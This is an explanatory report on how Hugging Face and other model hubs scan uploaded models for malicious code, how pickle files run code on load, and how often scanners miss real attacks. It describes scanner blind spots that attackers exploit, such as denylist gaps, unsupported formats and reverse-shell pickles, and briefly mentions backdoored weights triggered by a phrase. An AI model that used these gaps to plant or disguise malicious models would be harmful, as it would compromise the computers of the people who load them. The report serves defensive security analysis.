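# How well the scanners and safety labels of model hubs detect malicious models

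## What makes a model file malicious

A model hub is a website where people publish and download trained machine-learning models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub, on 28 February 2026. A few uploads contain an attacker's program, which runs when someone loads the model. It has that person's permissions on their computer, and can steal passwords or give the attacker control of the machine. Security researchers call this arbitrary code execution. Some hubs, especially Hugging Face, scan uploaded files and show a label such as "Safe" or "Unsafe" beside them.

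A model's weights are numbers, which cannot run code. The danger comes from other files in the repository and from file formats that store the weights together with instructions for reconstructing them.

### What a repository contains

Most of a repository's size comes from its weights, the numbers that training produced. A configuration file records the settings a program needs to rebuild the network, such as the type of model and the number of layers. Chat models usually come with a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Hugging Face stores the model card, the description shown on the model's web page, in the repository as README.md. Some repositories also include Python code.

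Custom code in a model repository usually has a legitimate purpose. Software can rebuild a standard network from its configuration alone, but a researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions has to include the code for it, or every user would have to rewrite it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Hugging Face's transformers library, which loads models, is supposed to run such code only when the user switches on the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

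Python files can contain code that a computer will run. So can chat templates, which the software running the model executes whenever it prepares a conversation. The model card cannot, although a reader may copy a command from it. Whether weights can contain executable code depends on the file format. Configuration files should hold only settings, but a flaw in the loading software can let them cause code to run. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an error in the transformers library that could let a crafted configuration file execute arbitrary code, even for users who had left `trust_remote_code` off. Version 5.3.0 fixed the error.

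### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, relies on it. An ordinary PyTorch model file is a ZIP archive with a pickle inside (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026, *SafePickle*). Safer formats exist, but pickle is still used. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories from the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). Pickle looks more common when files are counted instead of repositories. *SafePickle* reports more than 1.3 million pickle uploads over two quarters, against about 900,000 in the newer safetensors format. Part of the difference between the two counts may arise because the transformers library automatically saves training settings as a pickle file, which many people upload with the model.

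A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python's loader reads them in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. Most of the instructions are routine, such as adding a number to the stack or gathering items into a list. Qin and colleagues sort the sensitive ones into those that import a function or other object, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. The file does not need to contain the function's code. Pickle stores a function by its name, according to Python's *pickle* documentation, and by default the loader imports whatever the file names.

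Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless example. Someone saves a sentence for a friend in a pickle file and adds a few instructions in front of it. When the friend loads the file, four things happen:

1. The loader reaches an instruction of the type GLOBAL, with the name of a function called `exec`. This function comes with Python and runs any text it receives as a program. The loader imports it and puts it on the stack.
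2. The loader puts a piece of text on the stack. The text is a one-line program, a print statement.
3. The loader reaches an instruction called REDUCE, takes the text and the function off the stack, and calls the function on the text. A message appears on the screen.
4. The loader carries on with the remaining instructions, rebuilds the sentence and returns it.

The friend gets the sentence, as expected. If the one-line program had done something less visible than printing, the friend might have seen no sign of it. Loading the file was enough to run the program; nobody had to run the model or even have a working one. The Python documentation includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

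A scanner can read a pickle file's instructions without running them. Python includes a tool, `pickletools`, that lists the instructions, and an import scan uses it to collect the names of the functions that the file would import. These names show which functions a file uses but not what it does with them, and harmless files use some of the same functions as malicious ones. For example, `getattr`, which looks up a property of an object, is useful to an attacker, but Ohayon and colleagues point out that it also appears in the training-settings files that the transformers library saves.

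### Formats that store data instead of instructions

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) call pickle a code-based format, as opposed to data-based formats, which store a description of the model that the loading software uses to build it.

Safetensors is the simplest of these formats. A file starts with a short header in JSON, a text notation for names, numbers and lists, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* describes the rest as raw numbers. Nothing in the file names a function to call, so loading it gives an attacker's code no way to run. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page makes the same claim without qualification. However, the file holds only weights, so the program that uses them has to come from somewhere else. If that program is Python code in the same repository, the user still has to trust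 a stranger's code.

GGUF is a format for running language models on one's own computer. Qin and colleagues classify it, like safetensors, as a data-based format, but a GGUF file holds settings and a chat template as well as weights, so it can contain a script. JFrog, which sells scanners, lists GGUF in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* among the formats its product checks for malicious code.

Keras, another library for building models, saves a ZIP archive with a JSON description of the network's layers. One kind of layer can wrap arbitrary Python code, which a "safe mode", on by default, is meant to block. Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library, also keeps a JSON description in a ZIP archive. Its loader accepts only object types that are trusted by default or that the user has reviewed and approved.

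Reading JSON does not in itself run code, but the loader must then build the layers that the JSON describes. For each layer, it takes the name from the JSON, finds the Python class or function with that name, and calls it with the settings listed beside it. Loading a pickle involves the same import and call, except that an instruction in the file triggers them. Safety therefore depends on how strictly the loader checks the names. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, each of which allowed a crafted model to execute arbitrary code. Developers tightened the checks in response, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary.

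Using JSON does not in itself make a model file dangerous. Safetensors also uses JSON, for its header, which its loader needs only to find where each block of numbers begins. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can save a whole model as JSON without code, because the structure of such a model is fixed and the library already contains it.

### Which models count as malicious

A malicious model is a model repository that someone built to harm whoever downloads, loads or runs it. Cases are hard to classify when either the builder's intent or the intended victim is unclear.

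A harmless model does not count as malicious just because it contains code, though scanners often go by the presence of certain functions. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page notes that "code contained within model weights is not always malicious."

Demonstration files are harder to classify. Researchers test scanners on files much like the one with the print statement, and label them malicious because they use an attacker's technique. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 84 supposedly malicious files from a published test set and found that 16 of them only print text. They call a model malicious only when it does observable harm. This rule excludes the files that only print text, but it is too narrow as a definition, because a malicious file may do no harm on the machine used to test it. Four files in the set work only on Windows and did nothing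 on the Linux machines that Ali and Case used.

A well-meant model with insecure code does not count as malicious either. Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, a program that looks for risky patterns in Python code, on the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and it flagged 2,824 of them, or 7.7%. Most of the findings were trivial, but some were weaknesses an attacker could use later, such as a password left in the code or a download without an integrity check. Such code is a mistake rather than an attack, though the two can be hard to tell apart from the file alone. A harmless repository can also become malicious if someone hijacks the owner's account and replaces the files, so a verdict applies to a particular version rather than to its publisher.

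A model file with a backdoor in its weights counts as malicious if the backdoor is meant to harm the user. For example, someone can train a model to behave normally until its input contains a certain phrase, and then to write a security hole into the user's program. The weights may be in an ordinary safetensors file, with no code for a scanner to find. Studies of file scanners mostly exclude such backdoors. Digregorio and colleagues, for instance, consider attacks on "the host system itself rather than the functionality of the model." Results like theirs therefore don't measure how many backdoored models get past scanners.

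"Uncensored" models, from which somebody has removed the training that made them refuse harmful requests, fall outside the definition because they might help their users attack other people, whereas a malicious file targets the person who downloads it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with the practice, most of them compressed copies. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to generate malicious code or gain unauthorized access, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the company had removed one model advertised for offensive cyberattacks while others stayed up. That is a real content moderation problem, but a file scanner that passes an uncensored model makes an error only if the repository also contains something aimed at the person who downloads it.

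### Counting a scanner's mistakes

A scanner can go wrong in two ways. A false negative is a malicious file that it does not flag, and a false positive is a harmless file that it does. Ali and Case give both counts for PickleScan, an open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, on a test set of 336 files:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 79 | 5 (false negatives) | 84 |
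| Harmless files | 16 (false positives) | 236 | 252 |
| Total | 95 | 241 | 336 |

Recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags, which in this test set is 79 of 84, or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, 79 of 95, or 83%. The base rate is the share of all files that are malicious, 84 of 336, or 25%.

Malicious models are far rarer on hubs than in the test set, where they make up about a quarter. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, about one in 3,500. An earlier project that they cite, MalHug, found 91 among more than 705,000. Both studies could count only what their tools detected, so the true rates may be higher, but not close to a quarter.

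A scanner's precision depends heavily on how rare malicious files are. Suppose PickleScan made mistakes at the same rates as in the test set on 145,000 models, of which 41 were malicious. It would flag about 39 of the malicious models and about 9,200 harmless ones, so its precision would drop from 83% to about 0.4%, while its recall would not change. The 9,200 is not a forecast, because the harmless files in the test set are not a random sample of any hub. But when malicious files are very rare, even a modest false positive rate will produce far more false alarms than true ones.

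Recall also has a weakness, because it depends on who decided which files were malicious. Ali and Case's detector, ModelShield, runs each model and watches for harmful behavior. It flagged 47 of the 84 files labeled malicious and none of the harmless ones, so its precision was perfect and its recall was 56%. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran and did nothing harmful, and one more contained no attack. Without those 24 files, recall would be 47 out of 60, or 78%.

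## How hubs scan files and assign labels

When someone uploads a model to Hugging Face, as many as five scanners check its files. The hub runs the ClamAV antivirus program and the import scan for pickle files. Protect AI and JFrog, two companies that sell model scanners, check model files with their own products. The hub also looks files up in VirusTotal, a database of malware analyses. Hugging Face displays the results beside each file, along with a final label that combines them.

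An "Unsafe" label is a warning and does not block the download. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, users see a message if any file in a repository is unsafe, and the company advises the owner to remove that file. Ohayon and colleagues point out that users then have to decide for themselves whether to trust the file.

### What each scanner checks

ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, runs on every file in a repository. It mainly compares files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Each scanned file gets an "ok" or "infected" badge.

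It is unclear how well ClamAV detects malicious pickle files. Hugging Face states in *Pickle Scanning* that ClamAV does not cover them, but the page is probably out of date, since it still describes safetensors as an experiment. Cisco, which develops ClamAV and so has an interest in promoting it, announced that an updated version detects unsafe code in the common `.pt` and `.pkl` files. However, when Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face with the company's permission, ClamAV returned "No issue". The update may not have reached the hub by then.

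The import scan reads only pickle files, including those inside PyTorch models. It compares the functions that a file would import with lists of safe and unsafe functions. Users can open the full list of imports with a "pickle" button next to the file. Mend's *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*, documentation from another company that sells security checks, quotes two warnings, one about "imports that may be unsafe" and one about "imports that require your attention". The first presumably means that a function is on the unsafe list, and the second that it is on neither list. The scan reports "not a pickle" for other formats. However, it does not recognize every pickle file, and Digregorio and colleagues got this result for a malicious one.

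Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, reads more formats, including pickle, PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow's SavedModel and llamafile, which packs a language model and the program that runs it into one file. Guardian also unpacks archives inside other archives. It compares what it finds with a catalog of numbered threats. For example, PAIT-KERAS-100 stands for a Keras model with a Lambda layer, which can wrap arbitrary Python code. The result can be "No issue", "Suspicious" or "Unsafe".

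Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that the company treats any arbitrary code execution as unsafe, whatever the code is for, because inspection can miss harmful code that attackers have made to look innocent. A "Suspicious" result from Guardian may therefore mean only that the file can run code. For example, Digregorio and colleagues got this result for a Keras layer that did nothing.

JFrog takes the opposite approach and tries to work out what the code does. Its scanner identifies a model file by its first few bytes and its file extension. The formats that JFrog lists include PyTorch, pickle, NumPy, the older Keras format H5, SavedModel and GGUF. JFrog (2025), in a post announcing its partnership with Hugging Face, adds that the scanner also reads configuration files, and describes four steps:

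1. The scanner checks whether the model contains code.
2. It extracts the code and, if necessary, decompiles it, which turns compiled instructions back into something readable.
3. It rewrites the code in a standard form, so that it can examine how the code uses each function.
4. It discards the findings that turn out to be harmless.

The post illustrates this with the lookup function `getattr`. JFrog's scanner examines what the function looks up as well as its name. In the example, the function looks up the part of an object-detection model that processes an image, which is routine, so the scanner discards the finding. This method can determine whether files that Guardian labels "Suspicious" are malicious, but only if it analyzes the code correctly. Digregorio and colleagues report that JFrog's scanner rated the do-nothing Keras layer "Unsafe" and described its code as malicious. The scanner's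 other results are "No issue" and, for formats it does not support, "not a model".

VirusTotal works differently, because the hub does not send it the file. According to *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025), a post with one author from each company, the hub takes the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and checks whether VirusTotal has already analyzed a file with the same hash. If so, the hub shows whether the file was clean or malicious and links to the full public report (VirusTotal, 2025). Changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so VirusTotal can recognize a malicious file that is already in circulation but has no record of a newly created one. The post's opening line therefore overstates the check when it describes VirusTotal as "continuously" scanning more than 2.2 million repositories.

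The five scanners are also not fully independent of one another. According to Cisco, VirusTotal collects results from antivirus engines that include ClamAV. If ClamAV and VirusTotal both pass a file, VirusTotal's result may partly repeat ClamAV's. VirusTotal also wrote in 2025 that it was adding support for PickleScan, which the hub uses for its import scan.

### Denylists and allowlists

A scanner that checks function names can flag only those on a denylist of dangerous functions, or it can flag every function that is not on an allowlist of acceptable ones. Qin and colleagues compared three open-source scanners and found that ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist and PickleScan combines the two.

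A denylist misses any dangerous function that nobody thought to include. Python's standard library has many functions, and the packages installed to work with models add many more. An attacker needs only one useful function that is not on the list. Ali and Case found at least seven malicious uploads from a single Hugging Face account, and the uploads' names suggest that someone was testing for such gaps. The hub had flagged none of them when Ali and Case scanned them about a day after upload. Denylists also cause false alarms over functions with ordinary uses, such as `getattr`.

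An allowlist can stop an attack that nobody has foreseen because it flags any function that isn't on the list. It therefore also flags harmless functions that nobody has reviewed yet, and how often this happens depends on the files. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a test by Trail of Bits, the company that develops Fickling. The scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99% of harmless ones. The harmless files came from public Hugging Face repositories, and the company made the malicious ones by inserting attacks into them.

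Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Beyond F1*, using files they built themselves. Fickling flagged all 50 harmless examples on which it gave a verdict. These examples contained custom Python objects, which a general allowlist is unlikely to include. Both results are plausible, because an allowlist works well for models built from popular libraries but badly for unusual models, which researchers often publish.

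Allowlists can also let attacks through, because a function that is harmless in normal use may be dangerous when combined with others. Keras's developers added an allowlist to fix one of the flaws that Digregorio and colleagues had reported, but the researchers then found a way around it.

PickleScan combines the two kinds of list and puts functions that are on neither in a middle category. This avoids treating an unknown function as safe or dangerous, but leaves the user to decide. Few people who download a model can judge whether an unfamiliar import in it is normal.

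Hugging Face warns in *Pickle Scanning* that its scan "is not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. The company maintains the two lists on a best-effort basis, does not actively audit Python packages for safety, and asks people to email if it has flagged something safe by mistake. The page also proposes a stricter system, in which a file would list the permitted imports and the hub would flag a model that used any others.

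### From scanner results to a final label

Digregorio and colleagues found that a file's final label is the most severe result from any scanner. "Unsafe" outranks "Suspicious", which outranks "No issue", and a file with nothing worse than "No issue" is labeled "Safe". They tested four scanners but not VirusTotal.

Suppose that someone uploads `birds.pt`, an invented PyTorch model that recognizes birds in photographs. It is harmless, but it uses `getattr` to look up one of its own functions. The scanners might return these results:

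| Scanner | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | No known malware | No issue |
| Import scan | `getattr`, a function on the unsafe list | Unsafe |
| Guardian | Code that could run when the model loads | Suspicious |
| JFrog | A routine use of `getattr` | No issue |
| **Final label** | | **Unsafe** |

JFrog's result is the only one based on what the code does, but it makes no difference to the label. If the import scan had passed the file, Guardian's result would have made the label "Suspicious". Any scanner can cause a file to be flagged, and a clean result from another scanner does not remove the flag.

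This rule helps when one scanner catches a malicious model that others miss. In the test by Digregorio and colleagues, a malicious Keras model got the label "Unsafe" because Guardian caught it, although the other three scanners did not. The rule's recall is therefore at least as high as that of the best scanner. But its false positives include those of every scanner, so adding a scanner may increase them and can't reduce them.

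Lan and colleagues measured this effect with three open-source scanners. One of them, ModelAudit, flagged all 70 malicious examples but also 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Flagging a file whenever any of the three scanners flagged it gave the same totals.

JFrog promotes its scanner as a way to clear harmless models that other scanners have flagged. Under this rule, however, clearing a model does not change its label, so users will learn that JFrog cleared it only if they look at the individual scanner results. JFrog also warns in its documentation that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when it contains nothing malicious, or fail to mark a malicious one.

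### Files without a verdict

A scanner may return no verdict on a file because it does not support the format, the scan is queued or has failed, or nobody started one. None of these means that the file is safe. Lan and colleagues recorded such outcomes separately from clean results. ModelScan made no mistakes on the 67 examples for which it reached a verdict, but it failed to finish analyzing another 78. Counting those unfinished scans as passes would have meant accepting 48 malicious examples.

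Hugging Face's interface keeps these cases only partly separate. The table combines the company's documentation with what Digregorio and colleagues saw when they uploaded their test files:

| What happened | What the interface shows |
|---|---|
| The scanner read the file and found no threat | "No issue", or an "ok" badge |
| The scanner does not support the format | "not a pickle" (import scan), "not a model" (JFrog) or "No issue" (Guardian) |
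| The scan is waiting in a queue | "Queued" (JFrog), or no badge |
| The scan failed | No badge |
| Nobody has scanned the file yet | No badge or result |

*Malware Scanning* says a missing badge can mean that the scan is still running, is waiting to start or has hit an error, and offers no way to tell these apart except waiting a few minutes. Digregorio and colleagues also got an empty result from Guardian for one file, with no reason given.

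Guardian can return "No issue" for a file that it has no rules for. Users cannot distinguish this from a real pass, and the rule for the final label also seems to count it as one. Two malicious files in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, were labeled "Safe".

An unfinished scan may also keep a file from getting a final label. One malicious file in the same test stayed in JFrog's queue even after the researchers uploaded it again. The hub never gave it a final label, although Guardian had already rated it "Suspicious". The file with the empty Guardian result did get a label, based on JFrog's verdict. So the hub apparently waits for a queued scan but ignores an empty result, though one file of each kind is weak evidence. If `birds.pt` got stuck in the same way, its page would show no final label, despite the import scan's "Unsafe" result.

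People who download models with a command-line tool do not visit the model's page and may never see its label. In *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user of such a tool asked how to check the results before downloading. The answer was to request extra details, which are left out by default, when asking the hub for a repository's list of files. Hugging Face's *Interface* page for programmers describes a file's security status only as text and does not list the possible values, so a developer who wants to block unsupported files as well as unsafe ones has to find out by experiment what the hub returns for them.

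### When the scans run

ClamAV scans a repository every time someone commits (saves) a change to it. The import scan runs whenever someone uploads a pickle file. Guardian starts when the owner of a public repository uploads files. According to JFrog's documentation, its scanner automatically checks Hugging Face for new and updated models every few hours. The hub looks up VirusTotal's records when someone opens the page of a repository, folder or file.

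A new scanner starts with a backlog of models already on the hub. Hugging Face had more than a million model repositories when it added Protect AI's Guardian scanner in October 2024, and *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI* said that some models would not have a result yet. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories.

It is harder to find out what happens to old files when the detection rules change. The rules change often. Protect AI, for example, pays outside researchers for reports of new attacks, and by April 2025 it had worked through more than 200 of them to improve Guardian. A file that passed in 2024 might fail under the current rules, but only if somebody scans it again.

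Hugging Face does not promise in its documentation to rescan old files. In September 2025, its *Malware Scanning* page listed two triggers for ClamAV scans, commits and visits to a repository page. The second would have caused popular old files to be rescanned regularly. By July 2026, the page listed only commits. If the practice changed along with the wording, a file in a repository that nobody edits keeps its first ClamAV result indefinitely.

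Some signs suggest that the outside companies do more. A Protect AI report on a repository of test models listed the last scan as 14 hours earlier. That could have been a routine rescan or a response to a recent change to the files. Page visits probably do not cause Guardian to scan again. Protect AI answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face in one month, in about eight milliseconds each, which is enough time to fetch a stored result but not to read a large model. VirusTotal's result can change without a new upload, because the hub looks it up at each visit. For the other scanners, it is safest to assume that a result reflects the rules in force on the day of the scan.

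### Scanning on other hubs

Digregorio and colleagues compared the documentation of five hubs in 2025 and found scanning only on Hugging Face. Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, documented no malware or pickle scans of user-uploaded models. It relied mainly on isolating its online notebooks, where people can run models on Kaggle's computers. That protection ends when someone downloads the model. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub relied on standard file formats. PyTorch Hub, which does not store models, fetches Python code from repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and runs it on the user's computer without an automated check.

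TensorFlow Hub became part of Kaggle in 2023, so the two are not separate cases. A hub may scan files without documenting it, and practices may have changed since 2025. The comparison did not cover the Chinese hub ModelScope, the catalogs of the large cloud companies, or the model library of Ollama, a program for running language models at home.

Malicious models can spread between hubs regardless of the hubs' scanning policies. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm Malspark found five malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face in November 2026, and that one of the two accounts behind them also had a model on Ollama. A warning on Hugging Face would not have reached anyone who downloaded the model from Ollama.

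Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, announced on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. He expects Nvidia's engineers to help improve the platform's reliability and safety, but the announcement contains no plans for file scanning.

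## How many malicious models the scanners miss

Nobody knows what share of the malicious models on Hugging Face its scanners catch. Calculating this share, called recall, requires the total number of malicious models on the hub, which nobody has counted. Suppose the scanners had flagged 60 malicious models. Their recall would be 75% if the hub held 80 such models and 10% if it held 600. An outsider could not tell which was true, because an undetected malicious model looks like any other model.

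Inspecting a random sample by hand would not help much, because malicious models are so rare. At the rate that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, about one in 2,600, a sample of 10,000 models would contain about four. Researchers therefore use less direct evidence:

- They scan the hub with another tool and see what the hub did not flag.
- They run scanners on files that earlier researchers identified as malicious.
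- They study malicious models that someone discovered after the hub's scanners had passed them.

In recent tests on known samples, the open-source scanner PickleScan flagged 94% to 100% of the malicious files it could read. But it flagged only 56% of the malicious models that Ali and Case found among new uploads.

### Audits with a second scanner

Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* (2024) describes a scan of more than 400,000 Hugging Face models with ModelScan, the company's open-source scanner. ModelScan found 3,354 models using functions that can execute arbitrary code when someone loads or runs the model. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them (40%) as unsafe.

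Protect AI counted models that could run code, whether or not the code did any harm, so this does not mean that the hub missed 40% of malware. Harmless models can often run code too. ModelScan, for example, flags every Keras model with a Lambda layer, but *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found 72 Lambda layers on Hugging Face and only 15 models that used one for a malicious purpose. It also found 3,775 uses of the lookup function `getattr` in pickle-based models, and none of those it examined was an attack.

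The hub's miss rate for malicious models could have been higher or lower than 40%. If most attackers used well-known functions in pickle files, the hub would have caught most malicious models. It would have missed most of them if attackers preferred Keras, because its import scan read only pickle files at the time. The audit also leaves out any malicious model that ModelScan missed.

Protect AI's figures are better evidence about coverage. The company attributes most of the 1,347 cases to the limits of the hub's scanner. In a few cases, a pickle file called a function that the import scan should have flagged but didn't. One of these files was in a repository named `evil_test`, so it was probably an experiment. In other cases, the hub detected a dangerous function but showed no warning banner on the repository's page. At least one model in the audit looked like a real attack, with a Lambda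 layer that contacted a web address, downloaded a program and ran it.

Protect AI had a commercial interest in these findings, and its post ends by recommending Guardian, the scanner it sells. At the time of the audit, the hub had only two scanners, ClamAV and the import scan. Hugging Face added Guardian that October, and in 2025 it added JFrog's scanner and lookups in VirusTotal's database, for a total of five. Guardian reads Keras files, so the same audit would probably find a smaller gap today.

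For *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) downloaded 4,023 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories. These contained 22,834 model files, of which they classed 13,466 as using an unsafe format. The hub's scanner had flagged 5,137 of those 13,466 files, or 38%. Files in an unsafe format are not necessarily malicious, so this figure does not measure the share of malicious models that the scanner catches.

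The other 62% were not missed malware either, because Casey and colleagues called a file unsafe based on its format alone. More than half of the unflagged files were in the NumPy and ONNX formats, which Zhao and colleagues consider safe from code injection. The comparison shows that the hub's scanner covered few formats in 2024, but it doesn't show how well the scanner detected attacks.

Casey and colleagues looked for actual attacks with their own tool, ModelTracer, which loads a model inside an isolated container and records the Python functions that run and the system calls they make. The researchers then searched these records for suspicious activity, such as a network connection or the launch of another program. ModelTracer flagged 86 of 12,973 models, and the researchers reviewed those by hand and judged 14 malicious. Nine of the 14 opened a connection that could let an attacker control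 the computer. The other five were milder. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!".

The researchers give no miss rate for Hugging Face on these 14 models, but they report that it had labeled only one of them, for using `exec`.

To check whether ModelTracer had missed anything, Casey and colleagues also examined a random sample of 383 models by hand and found no malicious ones. The sample was too small to settle the question. If ModelTracer had missed 14 malicious models, as many as it found, a random sample of 383 from the 12,973 models would still contain none of them about two times in three.

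Zhao and colleagues covered far more of the hub. Their system, MalHug, ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and analyzed 705,991 model repositories. About 133,000 of these were empty. The analysis had four stages:

1. MalHug used the scanners Fickling and ModelScan to pick out suspicious models.
2. It extracted the code from them and, where necessary, decompiled it.
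3. It traced how data moved through the code. Code that reads a computer's settings and then sends them over the network, for example, may be stealing information. MalHug also compared the code with patterns typical of malicious commands.
4. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

They found 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle or a related format and 15 in Keras. The models' behavior included remote control and theft of sensitive information, though the reviewers concluded that some were only demonstrations by other researchers.

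Zhao and colleagues did not estimate MalHug's recall, because there was no good collection of confirmed malicious models to test it on. The 91 models it found are a minimum, since any malicious model that the first-stage scanners did not flag would never have reached the later stages, however revealing its code was. This also affects later research, because other teams have tested scanners on MalHug's finds, which favor attacks that Fickling or ModelScan could already recognize.

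Ali and Case avoided this filter by running every model and watching what it did. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploads on Hugging Face, and none among 30,000 models on ModelScope or 10,000 on Kaggle.

The researchers' detector, ModelShield, also misses malicious models. To find out how many, they ran several file scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and inspected every model that any scanner flagged. Of the 565 flagged models, 8 were malicious, and ModelShield had caught 5 of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their attack could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. The subset may contain more than eight malicious models, because the researchers did not inspect those that no file scanner flagged.

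Ali and Case also gave a language model, GPT-5.5, the activity records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had rated harmless. GPT-5.5 helped them find one more case, a model that ran an unauthorized but harmless command. ModelShield, the file scanners and GPT-5.5 each found something that another method had missed, so there are probably more malicious models that all of them would miss.

### Tests on known malicious models

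Recall is easy to calculate on a fixed set of malicious files, and PickleScan does well in such tests. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested it on 85 samples from MalHug's collection, and it flagged 84, or 99%. The paper's text gives 64 samples, but its results tables give 85, the only one of the two figures consistent with 84 detections. It is unclear how the researchers arrived at 85, since Zhao and colleagues reported only 76 malicious models in pickle-based formats.

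Ali and Case used 84 malicious files from a different published set. PickleScan detected 94% of them, and ModelScan detected 89%. Qin and colleagues started from the same set, removed one file that turned out to be harmless, and added nine examples of attacks designed to get past scanners. In their test, PickleScan missed none of the malicious files it could read, and ModelScan missed 7 of 83.

PickleScan's results differ partly because the researchers counted detections differently. Qin and colleagues included PickleScan's milder warning about unknown functions. Ali and Case apparently did not, since they attribute some of PickleScan's five misses to functions missing from its list of dangerous imports. Counting these warnings raises recall but also adds false alarms. A user who ignores them gets something closer to the 94%.

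Qin and colleagues calculated miss rates only from the files that each scanner could analyze, and reported the number of unreadable files separately. For someone deciding whether to load a model, however, an attack that the scanner could not read is as dangerous as one that it wrongly passed. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to read seven of the malicious files. If those seven count as misses, PickleScan's recall falls from 100% to 92%, or 85 of 92 files. ModelScan also failed to read two others, and counting all nine as misses lowers its recall from 92% to 83%.

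Results can also depend on how researchers run a scanner. Ali and Case report that Fickling detected only 2 of the 84 malicious files because it could not read PyTorch's archive format. Qin and colleagues tested nearly the same files and found that Fickling could read almost all of them and missed only 1.2% of those it read. The two teams may have used different versions or settings, and a recall figure for Fickling means little without the details of the test.

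These tests are not fully independent. Qin and colleagues report that the set of 84 files came from Hugging Face and earlier studies, including that of Casey and colleagues. The samples are also public, and MalHug's date from March 2022 to June 2024. By 2026, scanner developers had had plenty of time to add the functions these samples use to a denylist, so a scanner that still missed most of the samples would be badly out of date.

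Many of the samples are also crude, such as the 16 that only print text. Scanners can recognize these files by a function that has been on every denylist for years. An attacker who wants to steal passwords has more reason to avoid such an obvious function than someone who only wants to demonstrate that a model file can run code.

### Malicious models that others found later

A malicious model found on the hub without a warning is direct evidence that the scanners missed it. Such cases show which kinds of attack get through and how quickly the hub responds, but they are not enough to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many similar models remain undiscovered.

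In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub had not flagged as unsafe. Each contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to recognize similar files.

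The two models may never have harmed anyone. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than part of a campaign, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them. ReversingLabs also sells a product that detects such files and promotes it in the post. Its technical finding still holds, because its researchers made harmless test files with the same weakness and confirmed that PickleScan failed to flag code that ran when they loaded the files.

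Other security companies have reported similar gaps. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* mentions work by Wiz and Checkmarx on ways to deliver malware through pickle files. When JFrog's scanner joined the hub, SecurityBrief Asia reported that the scanner had found 25 malicious models there that no other scanner had detected. That figure is a selling point for JFrog, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many malicious models the other scanners caught or what JFrog counted as malicious.

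A case from 2026 looks more like a real attack. On 27 March, someone uploaded a model presented as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. It should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its model file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained a reverse shell. Ali and Case found it three days later. By then it had 108 downloads, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days, and Amazon took action against the attacker's server, which ran on its cloud service.

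The number of downloads doesn't show how many people were harmed, because some downloads may have come from automated tools, and a person who downloaded the file would also have had to load it. Still, three days is a long time for a file that gives a stranger control of the computer to be available for download.

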